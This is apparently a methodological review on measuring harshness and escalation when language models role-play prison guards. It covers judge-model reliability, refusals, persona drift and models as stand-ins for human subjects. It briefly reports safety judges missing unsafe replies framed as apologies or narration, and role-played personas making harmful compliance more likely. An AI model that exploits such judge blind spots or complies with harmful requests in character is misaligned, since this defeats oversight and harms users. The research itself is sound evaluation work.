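*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows how large the gap between agreement and kappa can look when models do the rating. It compared 21 models with human labels in about 541,000 judgements. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, at 0.511, with 84.9 per cent agreement. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this gap, because the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) would have to be 0.69, whereas two labels used equally often give 0.50. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that the human experts called a tie,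 but the kappa may include them, and the two figures are comparable only when they come from the same items.

### Coders who can tell who is speaking

A coder who expects guards to be cruel may find "Stand up. Now." menacing from a guard but ordinary from a hostel supervisor. The usual protection against this bias is blinding, which means not telling coders which condition a reply came from. Westover's coders didn't know which model wrote a reply or what traits its persona had, but there is no mention in the article of hiding the role from them.

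Shuffling the replies and removing the prompts is usually enough to hide the model, the persona and the warden's briefing from raters. The role is much harder to hide because the content of a reply can reveal it. For example, a reply that cancels yard time probably comes from a guard. In *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people who read dialogue from novels, scripts and video transcripts identified the speaker's role 90.8 per cent of the time.

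Replacing revealing words helps hide the setting from coders when comparing a prison with a hostel. "Cell" and "room" can both become "unit", and "yard" and "garden" can both become "outdoor hour". Masking can also delete evidence, for instance by replacing a prisoner's number with a name, so someone should record forms of address first. Coders can guess the setting after each rating, and if they do no better than chance, the masking worked.

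When masking fails, the experimenter can measure the coders' bias. Half the coders rate "Stand up. Now." as the words of a guard, and the other half rate it as the words of a hostel supervisor. Any difference in their average ratings comes from the label. If that difference is 0.5 points on the scale and the study's role effect is 0.6, most of the effect probably comes from the coders' bias. Recording what the guard did, such as taking away two hours of yard time, leaves less room for this bias than rating how cruel he sounded.

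### A language model as judge

Many studies now use another language model to score each reply according to a set of instructions. This makes it affordable to score tens of thousands of replies. Some of these judge models agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between the judge and human annotators and 0.76 between pairs of humans.

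Other judges do worse, and small changes can affect their scores. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 0.43. Adding one sentence asking for conservative judgements raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. Switching to GPT-5.5 raised kappa to 0.59, still below the 0.72 between human experts.

A judge model can have a good overall kappa and still fail in one category. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models rate chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were between 0.56 and 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A model scoring guards' behaviour could likewise be excellent at spotting insults but miss many veiled threats.

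A judge that does well on one kind of material may also do poorly on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a test of medical concept checking in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa with human annotators of 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on one benchmark and twentieth on another. A judge validated on prison scenes therefore needs a separate check on hostel scenes.

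Scoring errors that differ between settings are especially harmful because they can create a false role effect. Suppose guards and supervisors are both punitive in 20 per cent of replies, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the supervisors' harmless replies but 25 per cent of the guards', because words like "cell" sound ominous. The measured rates will be 26 per cent for supervisors (0.18 + 0.08) and 38 per cent for guards (0.18 + 0.20), a 12-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

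Repeating the ratings won't reveal such a problem, because a judge can repeat its mistakes. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini rated 200 responses twice for stereotypes and gave the same label to 94 per cent of them, which is a useful check on consistency. But Qwen 3 8B was also highly consistent in Norman and colleagues' tests, and it still chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions. Position doesn't matter when a judge scores one reply at a time, but other superficial features still affect its scores.

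Apologies can bias LLM judges that rate text for safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 judges two copies of the same text, one with an apology and a refusal added at the start. The judges should have rated the copies equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the apologetic one. In a more realistic test with texts from two different models, adding the apology shifted the results by at most 15 percentage points. Combining several judges made the ratings more robust but did not remove the bias. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less susceptible. The bias still matters for scoring guards, because a polite but punitive guard would write lines like "I'm sorry, but you've lost your yard time."

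A judge model can also make more errors when replies are written as stories. When *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote model replies this way, the share of unsafe replies that one safety judge missed rose by 0.24. Two other judges also missed more, while a fourth flagged slightly more safe replies as unsafe. Models playing guards sometimes narrate their actions, so a judge might score a guard who writes "he slides the bolt shut and smiles" as milder than one who says "I'm locking you in."

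An experimenter can easily test for both weaknesses by taking 50 replies, adding an apology to one copy of each, rewriting another copy as narration, and checking whether the scores change. The four guard replies at the start of this section can serve as a template for a further test. A usable judge must give the reply that politely imposes a penalty a high penalty score and a low insult score.

The judge also needs the right amount of context. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scores each message together with all the messages before it, to catch patterns that develop over a conversation. This would let a judge recognise the threat about cell 2, but a guard's earlier cruelty could also affect the score of a neutral sentence. Scoring a sample with and without the earlier messages would show how much they change the scores. The transcript should label each speaker, because the best models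 in Zhou and colleagues' test identified roles only about 69 per cent of the time.

Finally, the human ratings used to choose the judge's instructions shouldn't also be used to measure its accuracy. Dammu and colleagues tried 31 prompts for GPT-4 Turbo on 100 expert-rated conversations and reported the best prompt's accuracy on those same conversations, which was between 0.76 and 0.93 depending on the type of harm. Some of that accuracy will be due to luck, because they picked the best of 31, so accuracy on new conversations is probably lower. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo did better when it rated conversations on a four-point scale, which the researchers then converted to yes or no, than when it answered yes or no directly.

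### Refusals and broken character

Replies in which the model declines to play the part cannot be scored on any of these scales. In this invented example, the same model plays a guard and a hostel supervisor 100 times each. Mild replies score 2 and harsh ones score 8.

| | Refused | Mild | Harsh | Average without refusals | Harsh, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 40 | 30 | 30 | 5.0 | 30% |
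| Supervisor | 0 | 70 | 30 | 3.8 | 30% |

The model was harsh equally often in both roles, but discarding the refusals makes the guard look 1.2 points more severe because, in this example, refusals replaced mild replies. If they had replaced harsh replies, the guard would look milder than one played by a model that never refused. An experimenter can't observe which kind of reply a refusal replaced.

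Scoring refusals as 0 would treat them as gentle replies, so it is better to report the refusal rate beside the average for the remaining runs and show how far the missing scores could move the result. The guard's average would be 3.0 if all 40 refusals had scored 0 and 7.0 if they had all scored 10. The supervisor's average of 3.8 falls within that range, so we can't tell from this study which role is harsher on average.

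A character's refusal should be scored separately from the model's refusal to continue the role-play. A guard who says "I'm not punishing a man for being tired" is still in character and gets a low penalty score. A prisoner who says "I won't stand" is openly resisting. "I can't continue with this" could come from either the prisoner or the chatbot, so coders need a category for unclear cases. They should also separate refusals from replies in which the model writes both parts or produces unreadable text. Coders should label the model's first reply, before any retry, because retries turned refusals into shocks in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment.

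Software can miss refusals. In the experiment where a model divided points between two groups, Bose's program searched for typical refusal phrases typed with straight apostrophes. The model used curly ones, so the program classed its refusals as unreadable output until Bose found the error. The refusals became the main result, and the persona wasn't all that affected them. With no persona, naming the study raised the refusal rate from 14.4 to 23.8 per cent when the groups had their original names, but lowered it from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent when the groups were fictional and created by a coin flip. The remaining data can't show whether these refusals raised or lowered Bose's scores for in-group favouritism.

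## Testing whether behaviour escalates over repeated interactions

Once every reply has a score, an experimenter can plot a guard's scores over time to see whether they rise. A rise does not by itself establish escalation, because the situation may also have changed. If the script has the prisoner stand up slowly on the second day and throw his tray on the twelfth, the guard may be responding to a worse offence. If the prisoner has begun to insult him, the guard may be retaliating. A prisoner may also apologise more on later days only because the guard has started to threaten him.

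The average score across guards can rise even when no guard's behaviour changes. If one guard always scores 4 and another always scores 8, the average rises from 6 to 8 when the milder one breaks character and drops out of the data. Researchers testing for escalation therefore have to track each guard separately.

### What a lag coefficient shows

A lag coefficient measures how strongly one score predicts the next. In its simplest form, the model is

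Yₜ = μ + φ(Yₜ₋₁ − μ) + error

where Yₜ is the guard's score in interaction t, μ is his long-run mean and φ is the lag coefficient. For GPT-5.1's guards, Westover reports a coefficient of 0.57 and a mean of 6.84. Those figures are doubtful, but they serve well as an example. After a guard scores 9, his next three expected scores are

6.84 + 0.57 × (9 − 6.84) = 8.07

6.84 + 0.57 × (8.07 − 6.84) = 7.54

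6.84 + 0.57 × (7.54 − 6.84) = 7.24

or about 8.1, 7.5 and 7.2. A guard who scores 4 would instead move up, to about 5.2, 5.9 and 6.3. The same coefficient thus describes harsh guards softening and mild guards hardening, and a larger one (below 1) only makes the return to the mean slower. Westover's full regression also includes the dehumanizing language in the previous reply, which would slow the fall for a guard who used a lot of it.

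Westover nevertheless concludes that severe guards "tended to maintain or escalate rather than de-escalate". The lag coefficient can't support this, because it doesn't depend on the direction of change. The scores 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and the same scores in reverse both have a lag coefficient of 1. Only the intercept differs, at 1 for the rising scores and −1 for the falling ones, and Westover's table of results omits the intercepts.

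The same problem affects Westover's claim that authoritarian guards escalated more steeply. The claim is based on lag coefficients of 0.68 to 0.75 for highly authoritarian guards and 0.46 to 0.47 for the least authoritarian. After an unusually high score, 56 per cent of the distance from the mean would remain two interactions later with a coefficient of 0.75, but only 22 per cent with a coefficient of 0.47. Authoritarian guards would then stay harsh for longer after a harsh reply, rather than grow harsher with each interaction.

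Stable differences between guards can also look like persistence. Westover estimates that 43 per cent of the variance in the GPT-5.1 guards' scores comes from differences between personas. Those differences alone would give successive scores a correlation of 0.43, even if no reply affected the next one. Giving each guard a separate baseline, as Westover's regression does, should remove most of this correlation.

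Counting sudden rises can also suggest escalation where there is none. Westover defines an "escalation event" as a rise of two or more points from one interaction to the next. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.27, a lag coefficient of 0.57 and no trend, each guard would show about 1.6 such rises by chance over 36 interactions, and as many falls of the same size. The time until a guard's first severe reply is also a poor measure. If every reply has the same 10 per cent chance of being severe, no guard is escalating, but half will have given a severe reply by the seventh interaction and 98 per cent by the thirty-sixth.

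### A slope for each guard

A model that does test for escalation has to include time. A simple version is

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢt + cₑ + rᵢₜ

where i is one guard, t is the number of the interaction (starting from 0), aᵢ is that guard's starting level, bᵢ is how much his score changes per interaction, cₑ is the effect of the type of event (a count, a meal, a broken rule) and rᵢₜ is what remains. Escalation means that the slope bᵢ is positive. Westover's regression has no term for the day, the interaction number or the type of event, so it could not have detected escalation if there was any.

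The event term matters because the timing of scripted events can produce a slope even if the guard's behaviour doesn't escalate. Westover's guards respond to rule violations on days 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14, with none in the first three days and three in the second week. If a guard has one interaction a day and always scores 6 on ordinary days and 8 on violation days, a straight line through his 14 scores rises by about 0.07 points a day, or nearly 0.9 points from the first day to the last. Adding the event term brings the slope to zero. This correction only works if each type of event happens both early and late, because otherwise the statistical model can't separate the effect of the event from the effect of the date.

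Suppose, as an invented example, that the average slope is 0.03 points per interaction, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.05. Over the 35 steps from the first interaction to the last, harshness would rise by about 1 point, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.75. The variation in slopes between guards also matters. An average of 0.03 could mean that all the guards became slightly harsher or, more worryingly for a safety researcher, that a quarter of them became much harsher and the rest stayed the same.

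The leftover term r in this model includes persistence, the tendency of successive scores to resemble each other. Persistent scores carry less information than the same number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.57 between successive scores, 36 scores tell us about as much about a guard's mean as 10 independent scores would. Ignoring this makes the reported intervals too narrow. If the scores for a guard's replies have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the guard's total rise over 36 interactions is roughly 1 point, so no single guard can provide convincing evidence of a 1-point rise. Averaging over 100 guards reduces the standard error to about 0.1, provided that their true slopes are similar.

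Researchers who keep the previous score in the equation alongside the interaction number need to divide the interaction number's coefficient by 1 − φ to recover the slope. If φ, the coefficient on the previous score, is 0.57, a true slope of 0.03 would appear in the results as 0.013, which a reader could easily dismiss as negligible.

A straight line fitted to the scores can also have a slope near zero when a guard becomes harsher for ten interactions and then softens, so the report should include the average score for each interaction number as well. The slope will also be limited if a guard starts at 9 on a ten-point scale, because the score has almost no room to rise. A positive slope shows escalation but doesn't show that the guard role caused it. To test that, the experimenter has to run the hostel supervisor through the same events and compare the two slopes.

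### Who plays the prisoner

The choice of opponent determines whether a rising slope can be attributed to the guard.

| Prisoner | What it isolates | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A script in a fixed order | Changes in the guard, because every guard reads the same lines | Any reaction to the guard, and the difference between a late scene and a harsh one |
| Another model, live | The course of the whole relationship, including retaliation | Equal treatment of the guards |
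| Fixed scenes in random order | The effect of a scene's position, separate from its content | A story that builds from day to day |

A live prisoner is the most realistic choice, but the results are the hardest to interpret. The experimenter can add the hostility of the prisoner's last message to the slope model to test whether the guard becomes harsher by more than the prisoner's behaviour explains. However, if the guard provoked that hostility, adjusting for it removes part of the escalation the experimenter wanted to study. It is best to report both slopes, because the adjusted slope describes the guard's behaviour and the unadjusted slope describes how the pair behaves together.

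Two models talking to each other may also change for reasons that have little to do with prisons. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, object that such set-ups don't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of models interacting. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. It also cites a study in which instructions to debate made the models' personas less stable, which is a concern here because the guard and prisoner have opposed goals. Using several models as the prisoner would show whether a trend depends on one partner. *The Assistant Axis* took this precaution by having three models play the user.

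Replaying one live prisoner's lines to a new guard helps to separate retaliation from escalation. When the first guard has grown harsher and the second does too after reading the same lines, the prisoner's messages were probably enough to cause the change. If the second guard stays mild, the cause was either something in the first guard's own replies or chance, and repeated replays can rule out chance.

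Randomizing the order of scenes is the simplest way to keep each scene from always falling on the same day. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used prewritten questions and generated each of their long dialogues twice, with the questions in different orders. A prison study could draw a new order for every run without needing more runs. Each scene would have to make sense anywhere in the sequence, as "He stands up eleven seconds after the others" does. "He mocks you again" would not work because it assumes he has mocked you before.

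The experimenter can also repeat the same scene after different numbers of interactions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut their dialogues off at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each. They put each question to a copy of the dialogue, so earlier tests didn't affect later ones. A prison study could present the same prisoner, slow to get up for the morning count, after 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 36 earlier interactions. Only the history would differ, so this comparison would closely match the definition of escalation.

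The test has to measure conduct and show the direction in which it changes. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking simulated people questions, such as what motivates them at this stage of life, and calculating how far each answer has moved from the one they gave at the start. A guard who becomes kinder and one who becomes crueller could therefore have the same distance score. Asking guards about themselves may also miss changes in their conduct. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models kept describing their personas correctly when asked, while their behaviour in free conversation moved away from those personas.

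### Transcript, summary or fresh start

The experimenter also chooses whether to give the model the full transcript of earlier days, a summary, or no record of them.

Fresh starts are a good control because nothing carries over from one interaction to the next. If replies still get harsher in later scenes, the scenes themselves are the cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the slope is 0.05 points per interaction with the full transcript and 0.03 with fresh starts. The history then accounts for only 0.02 points per interaction, or 0.7 points over the whole simulation.

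Summaries are practical for long simulations, but if a model playing a harsh guard writes its own, the notes may become harsher and make its later behaviour escalate. This can really happen in systems where models summarise their own history. An experimenter who wants to exclude it can give every guard the same neutral log of events.

If the model sees the full transcript, the guard's earlier replies may drive the later ones. After ten replies in which the guard threatens people, another threat is a likely continuation of the text, even if nothing has accumulated except examples of how this guard talks.

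To test whether a guard's own earlier replies contribute to escalation, an experimenter can take a transcript of twelve interactions, replace the guard's harsh replies with mild ones of similar length, leave the prisoner's lines unchanged, and generate the next reply many times from both versions. Suppose the guard's average harshness score was 5.0 on the first day and is 7.0 after the original transcript, but only 5.4 after the edited one. Then 1.6 points of the 2.0-point rise, or 80 per cent, depended on the guard's own earlier replies. If the score were still 7.0 after the edited transcript, the prisoner's conduct or the length of the conversation would be a better explanation.

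This test needs a scripted prisoner, because a live one might have answered the guard's original harsh message with "Stop shouting at me", which makes no sense once a polite request replaces that message. The reverse test, which replaces a mild guard's replies with harsh ones, is also worth running because it would show whether a model can become harsh by reading harsh replies it didn't write.

*The Assistant Axis* offers some evidence for its conclusion that a model's internal state depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous state. The paper measured how close a model's internal activity was to its usual state as a helpful assistant. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. If guards work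 the same way, what the prisoner has just done will matter more than eleven days of history. But the paper studied ordinary chatbots with no assigned role and did not enter the previous position and the latest message into the same analysis, so the rewriting test is still necessary.

### Which way long conversations push a guard

Models tend to lose an assigned character over a long conversation, which would usually make a harsh guard milder. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) provides an early method for measuring this. The researchers give a chatbot an instruction, such as to answer everything with lots of joy, and later ask a question that could lead it to break the instruction, such as one about its most disappointing experience. A short program scores the answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers average the scores over many conversations.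 They found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B, now an old model, talked to a copy of itself.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues extended this kind of test to more than 100 rounds, with seven models and eight fictional characters. The models played their characters less and less faithfully, especially when users kept giving them ordinary tasks instead of talking about the character. By the last round, the researchers found 41 per cent fewer patterns of wording that distinguished the characters' replies from the plain chatbot's (95 per cent interval: 37 to 46 per cent). Larger models drifted less, but still drifted. The dialogues fitted easily within the models' context windows, so the opening character description was available throughout.

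The models also refused harmful requests more often as the dialogues went on. At the start, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone as painfully as possible. After 102 rounds in the role, it refused. A model playing a guard that drifted in this way would threaten and humiliate prisoners less over time. It might also refuse more often to continue, so the experimenter needs to count refusals by day as well as by role.

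The cause is less certain than the pattern. According to Leins and colleagues, one hypothesis is that the opening instruction carries less weight as the conversation grows. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives a similar account, in which recent text outweighs earlier instructions and replies revert to the model's default behaviour.

Models can also drift away from their usual assistant character during a conversation, which *The Assistant Axis* calls "persona drift". The researchers tested three open models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in philosophical discussions about AI and with emotionally vulnerable users. In a separate test, the further a role had moved a model from the assistant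 character, the more often the model complied with a harmful request in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The choice of role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon produced more harmful replies.

The two sets of results are compatible because the models started in different roles. The models tested by Luz de Araujo and colleagues began in character and drifted back towards the assistant, while those in *The Assistant Axis* began as the assistant and drifted away. A model playing a guard begins in character, so the first pattern is the better guide, at least if the guard persona is harsher than the assistant. A guard with no persona has less character to drift out of. A prisoner who breaks down in tears might pull the guard away from the assistant, as vulnerable users did, though nobody seems to have tested this with guards.

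Drift out of character therefore complicates the results for both roles. If hostility stays flat, the loss of character may be cancelling out a tendency to escalate, which may partly explain why hostility mostly stayed flat or fell in Campedelli and colleagues' conversations. A rebellious prisoner who drifts back towards the helpful assistant would obey more each day, which would look the same as growing submission to the guard. Running the same rebellious character as a hostel guest would help to distinguish drift from submission. If he becomes just as compliant there, the guard's power is probably not the cause.

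Repeating the role prompt reduces drift but does not eliminate it. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models played students with ADHD. Four judge models, which did not see the persona, rated the symptoms every four turns. Repeating the full persona cut the rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent compared with no intervention, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22 to 27 per cent. The most effective method cut it by 87 per cent, using a separate model to compare recent behaviour with the first ratings and write instructions to correct the difference.

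That last method would ruin a test for escalation because it means telling any guard who has become harsher or softer to return to his original level of harshness. Repeating the original role prompt on a fixed schedule is safer, as long as every condition uses the same schedule and some runs omit the repeated prompts.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also track changes in its internal activity. Anthropic's persona vector method represents a trait as a direction in that activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is the difference between the model's average activity in replies that show the trait and in replies that don't. A vector for cruelty could show whether the activity behind a guard's replies was moving in that direction before the wording changed much. Researchers would still need to check the results against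 human ratings of the replies, because an internal change without harsher behaviour is not escalation as defined here.

### Six days in a prompt

Writing "Day 6" in a prompt only adds two words to the model's input, whereas the Stanford volunteers had lived through five days by that point. Haney (2026) writes in a newspaper commentary, *Prison methods are as bad as you've heard*, that mistreatment and emotional breakdowns emerged at Stanford in "six short days". By then, the prisoners had spent several nights in the cells, and the guards had worked repeated eight-hour shifts with the same colleagues.

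A simulated fortnight is much smaller than a real one. Westover limited each reply to 500 tokens, so 36 replies come to at most 18,000 tokens, or roughly 13,000 words, and the model does not get tired while writing them. People can also get used to shouting at someone, so that it stops shocking them within days. Earlier text can have a similar effect on a model's replies, but the rewriting test would remove that effect at once, which is impossible with a person's memory.

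A simulation with only one guard also leaves out peer influence, since the guard has no hostile colleague to copy. An experimenter can add other guards, or write "You have slept four hours and your colleagues think you're soft" into the prompt. A harsher reply would then show how the model writes a tired guard under peer pressure, which may or may not resemble how fatigue and pressure affect people.

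The day number can affect the replies by itself, because a model trained on accounts of the Stanford prison experiment may associate the sixth day with the experiment's worst moments. To check, the experimenter can present one scene with no history and change only the label, from "Day 1" to "Day 6" to "Day 12". If the guard is harsher on "Day 6", part of any apparent escalation comes from the label, so it would be safer to number the interactions without mentioning days.

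## Comparing model effects with human effects

We would learn little from Westover's claim that the guard role affects models more strongly than people, even if its arithmetic were right. The claim rests on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between group means by the standard deviation (SD). A large d can therefore mean that the role changed behaviour a lot, or that the members of each group varied little.

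### The same two points

Suppose that people and a model both average 6 as prison guards and 4 as hostel supervisors, on the same ten-point scale. The people's scores have an SD of 2.0 and the model's runs an SD of 0.8:

people: d = (6 − 4) / 2.0 = 1.0

model: d = (6 − 4) / 0.8 = 2.5

The role shifted human and model scores by two points each, but anyone who reads only the d values will conclude that the model is two and a half times as susceptible to the role as humans are.

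A model can have a larger d than people even when the difference between its average ratings is smaller. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, had 374 people rate how ethical various acts were, from −4 to +4, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the same acts ten times. People rated setting traps for stray cats at −2.78 on average and setting traps for rats at 1.24, a difference of 4.02. The model's averages were −3.96 and −1.59, a difference of 2.37. But the model gave nearly the same ratings every time, so the published SDs imply a d of about 2.1 for people and 9.2 for the model.

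The standard deviation in a model study also depends partly on the experimenter's choices. It usually rises when the experimenter gives each guard a different persona or raises the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random. Models do not always vary less than people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared two models with matched human respondents and found that the models' answers to questions about authority and social trust often varied as much as people's or more.

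It is safer to report the difference in points, or to divide both differences by the human SD, which gives 1.0 for both people and the model in the invented example. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, divides the gap between model and human averages by the human SD (a statistic called Glass's Δ) and reports the ratio of the two SDs separately. In the invented example, that ratio would be 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4.

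### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is whatever a study has a sample of and generalises over. In a model study it can be a run, a persona, a wording of the prompt or a model, depending on the claim:

| Claim | Unit | Number in Campedelli and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| This model is harsh when it reads this exact prompt | Run | 10 per scenario |
| Guards are harsh whatever their character | Persona | 3, including the blank one |
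| The guard role produces harshness however one words it | Wording | 1 basic text |
| Language models in general are harsh as guards | Model | 4 in the final analysis |

The study's 2,400 conversations sound like a large sample, but for the last claim the sample is four.

Replies from one simulated guard resemble each other, so each additional reply adds less information than a reply from a new guard. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model studies:

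design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of replies per guard and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between guards. Westover's GPT-5.1 guards had 36 episodes each and a reported intraclass correlation of 0.43:

1 + 0.43 × 35 = 16.05

4,320 / 16.05 = 269

The 4,320 episodes therefore provide about as much information about the average guard as 270 independent ones. The true standard error is four times the one that assumes independence (√16 = 4). If the prisoners' replies are equally alike, Westover's confidence interval for GPT-5.1 would extend roughly 0.44 on either side of d instead of 0.11. The value of d would not change.

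Longer simulations would barely increase the effective sample size, which is currently 269. With 72 episodes per guard, the design effect would rise to 31.5, and the 8,640 episodes would provide as much information as 274 independent ones. Doubling the number of guards instead would double the effective sample size.

The same problem arises with wordings and models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their replies as a single unit. Counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample more than a hundredfold for one of its measurements. When models are the unit, the usual statistical corrections need about 50 of them. GYROval reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent has an actual rate of 8 to 12 per cent. It is better for a study of four models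 to report each one separately. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends publishing the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation so that readers can do these calculations themselves.

Even with the right unit, runs of one model are not a sample of people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh runs can be independent draws from a model's output distribution, but they all come from the same parameters and training. From a thousand runs, we can estimate very precisely what this model tends to write, but we can't learn how people differ, as we could from a thousand people.

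### What large replications found

If models generally responded to experiments as people do, a prison simulation run with models would be informative even without a matching human study. Cui, Li and Zhou tested whether they do in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024, later published in *Nature Computational Science*), using 156 experiments from psychology and management journals. They gave three models the original written scenarios and generated as many replies as each study had participants.

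| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Significant main effects where people showed none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Difference between group averages, relative to people | +147% | +271% | +234% |
| SD within groups, relative to people | −45% | −52% | −44% |

The second row makes the impressive result in the first much less informative. Across all main effects, 80.6 per cent of GPT-4's results and 73.4 per cent of the human results were significant. This implies that GPT-4 found a significant effect in about 85 per cent of the cases where people had shown one, and in 68 per cent of the cases where they had not. A significant result from GPT-4 therefore raises the odds that people show the effect by only about a quarter (0.85 / 0.68 = 1.25). Some of the human null results probably came from samples too small to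 detect a real effect, so GPT-4's significant results may be somewhat more informative than this ratio suggests.

The last two rows show that the models exaggerated effects both by producing larger differences than people did and by having smaller SDs. Using a shared scale corrects only for the smaller SDs. If a model's guards differed from its supervisors by more points than human guards differed from human supervisors, the model might exaggerate every effect. To show that the guard role is special, a researcher would have to find that the model exaggerates the role's effect more than it exaggerates ordinary effects.

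Cui and colleagues excluded experiments that ran over long periods or involved group interaction, so their replication rates don't directly measure how well models reproduce behaviour in a prison, where people live together for days. GPT-4 also reproduced only 41.5 per cent of effects in studies involving race, compared with 76.8 per cent in the others. The researchers suspect this is because models are trained to avoid controversial answers. Similar training could make a model unusually gentle when it plays a guard.

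Larger models are better at reproducing the direction of human effects. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters failed to do so in six of nine laboratory experiments, while one with 72 billion succeeded in seven.

### The dispute over stand-ins

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for using models to simulate human participants. They cite a study by Hewitt and others of 70 preregistered experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in treatment effects after an adjustment for measurement error. They also cite Park and others, who built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents predicted these people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Anthis and colleagues list five obstacles: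 too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by mechanisms unlike those in humans, and poor generalisation. They think all five can be addressed, but for now they recommend simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false positive does less harm.

A strong correlation between model effects and human effects is weaker evidence than it appears, because it doesn't show whether the effects are the same size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hewitt's model-predicted effects correlated strongly with the human effects but were too large. The correlation would be perfect even if every model effect were exactly three times the human one.

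Accuracy like the 85 per cent figure can come from predicting what most people answer. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used four other datasets to compare the models with a rule that predicts the average answer for everyone. The rule was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the differences between people. A model like this could accurately predict how the average guard behaves but be almost no help in predicting which guards will be cruel.

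*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) is the best-known case against using models as stand-ins for people. Eight models each played 1,000 sessions of a game in which two players ask for 11 to 20 shekels. Each player receives the amount requested, plus 20 more if it is exactly one shekel less than the other player's request. The typical answer among 108 people was 17, but the advanced models other than GPT-3.5 mostly chose 19 or 20. No model reproduced the human distribution. When the researchers changed the rules to make 20 more attractive, people chose 19 more often, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers.

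Gao and colleagues suspect that models succeeded in earlier studies partly because they had memorized famous games, whose instructions they could reproduce perfectly. Cui and colleagues tested for memorization by comparing older and newer studies. GPT-4 replicated 75.0 per cent of effects from before 2022 and 68.2 per cent of later ones, which was not a significant difference. But none of their 156 experiments is likely to be as familiar as the Stanford prison experiment.

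Schröder and colleagues found that models' ratings changed less than people's when they reworded 30 moral scenarios to change the meaning but little of the text. For example, one scenario had someone close a lift door on an elderly neighbour, and the reworded version replaced the neighbour with an elderly mosquito. People's average rating of that act rose from −2.36 to 1.22, and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.47 to −3.28. Over all 30 scenarios, ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points in people, 0.42 in GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 in Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The scenarios were designed to be a hard test, and the comparison was not quite even because the models also received sample ratings.

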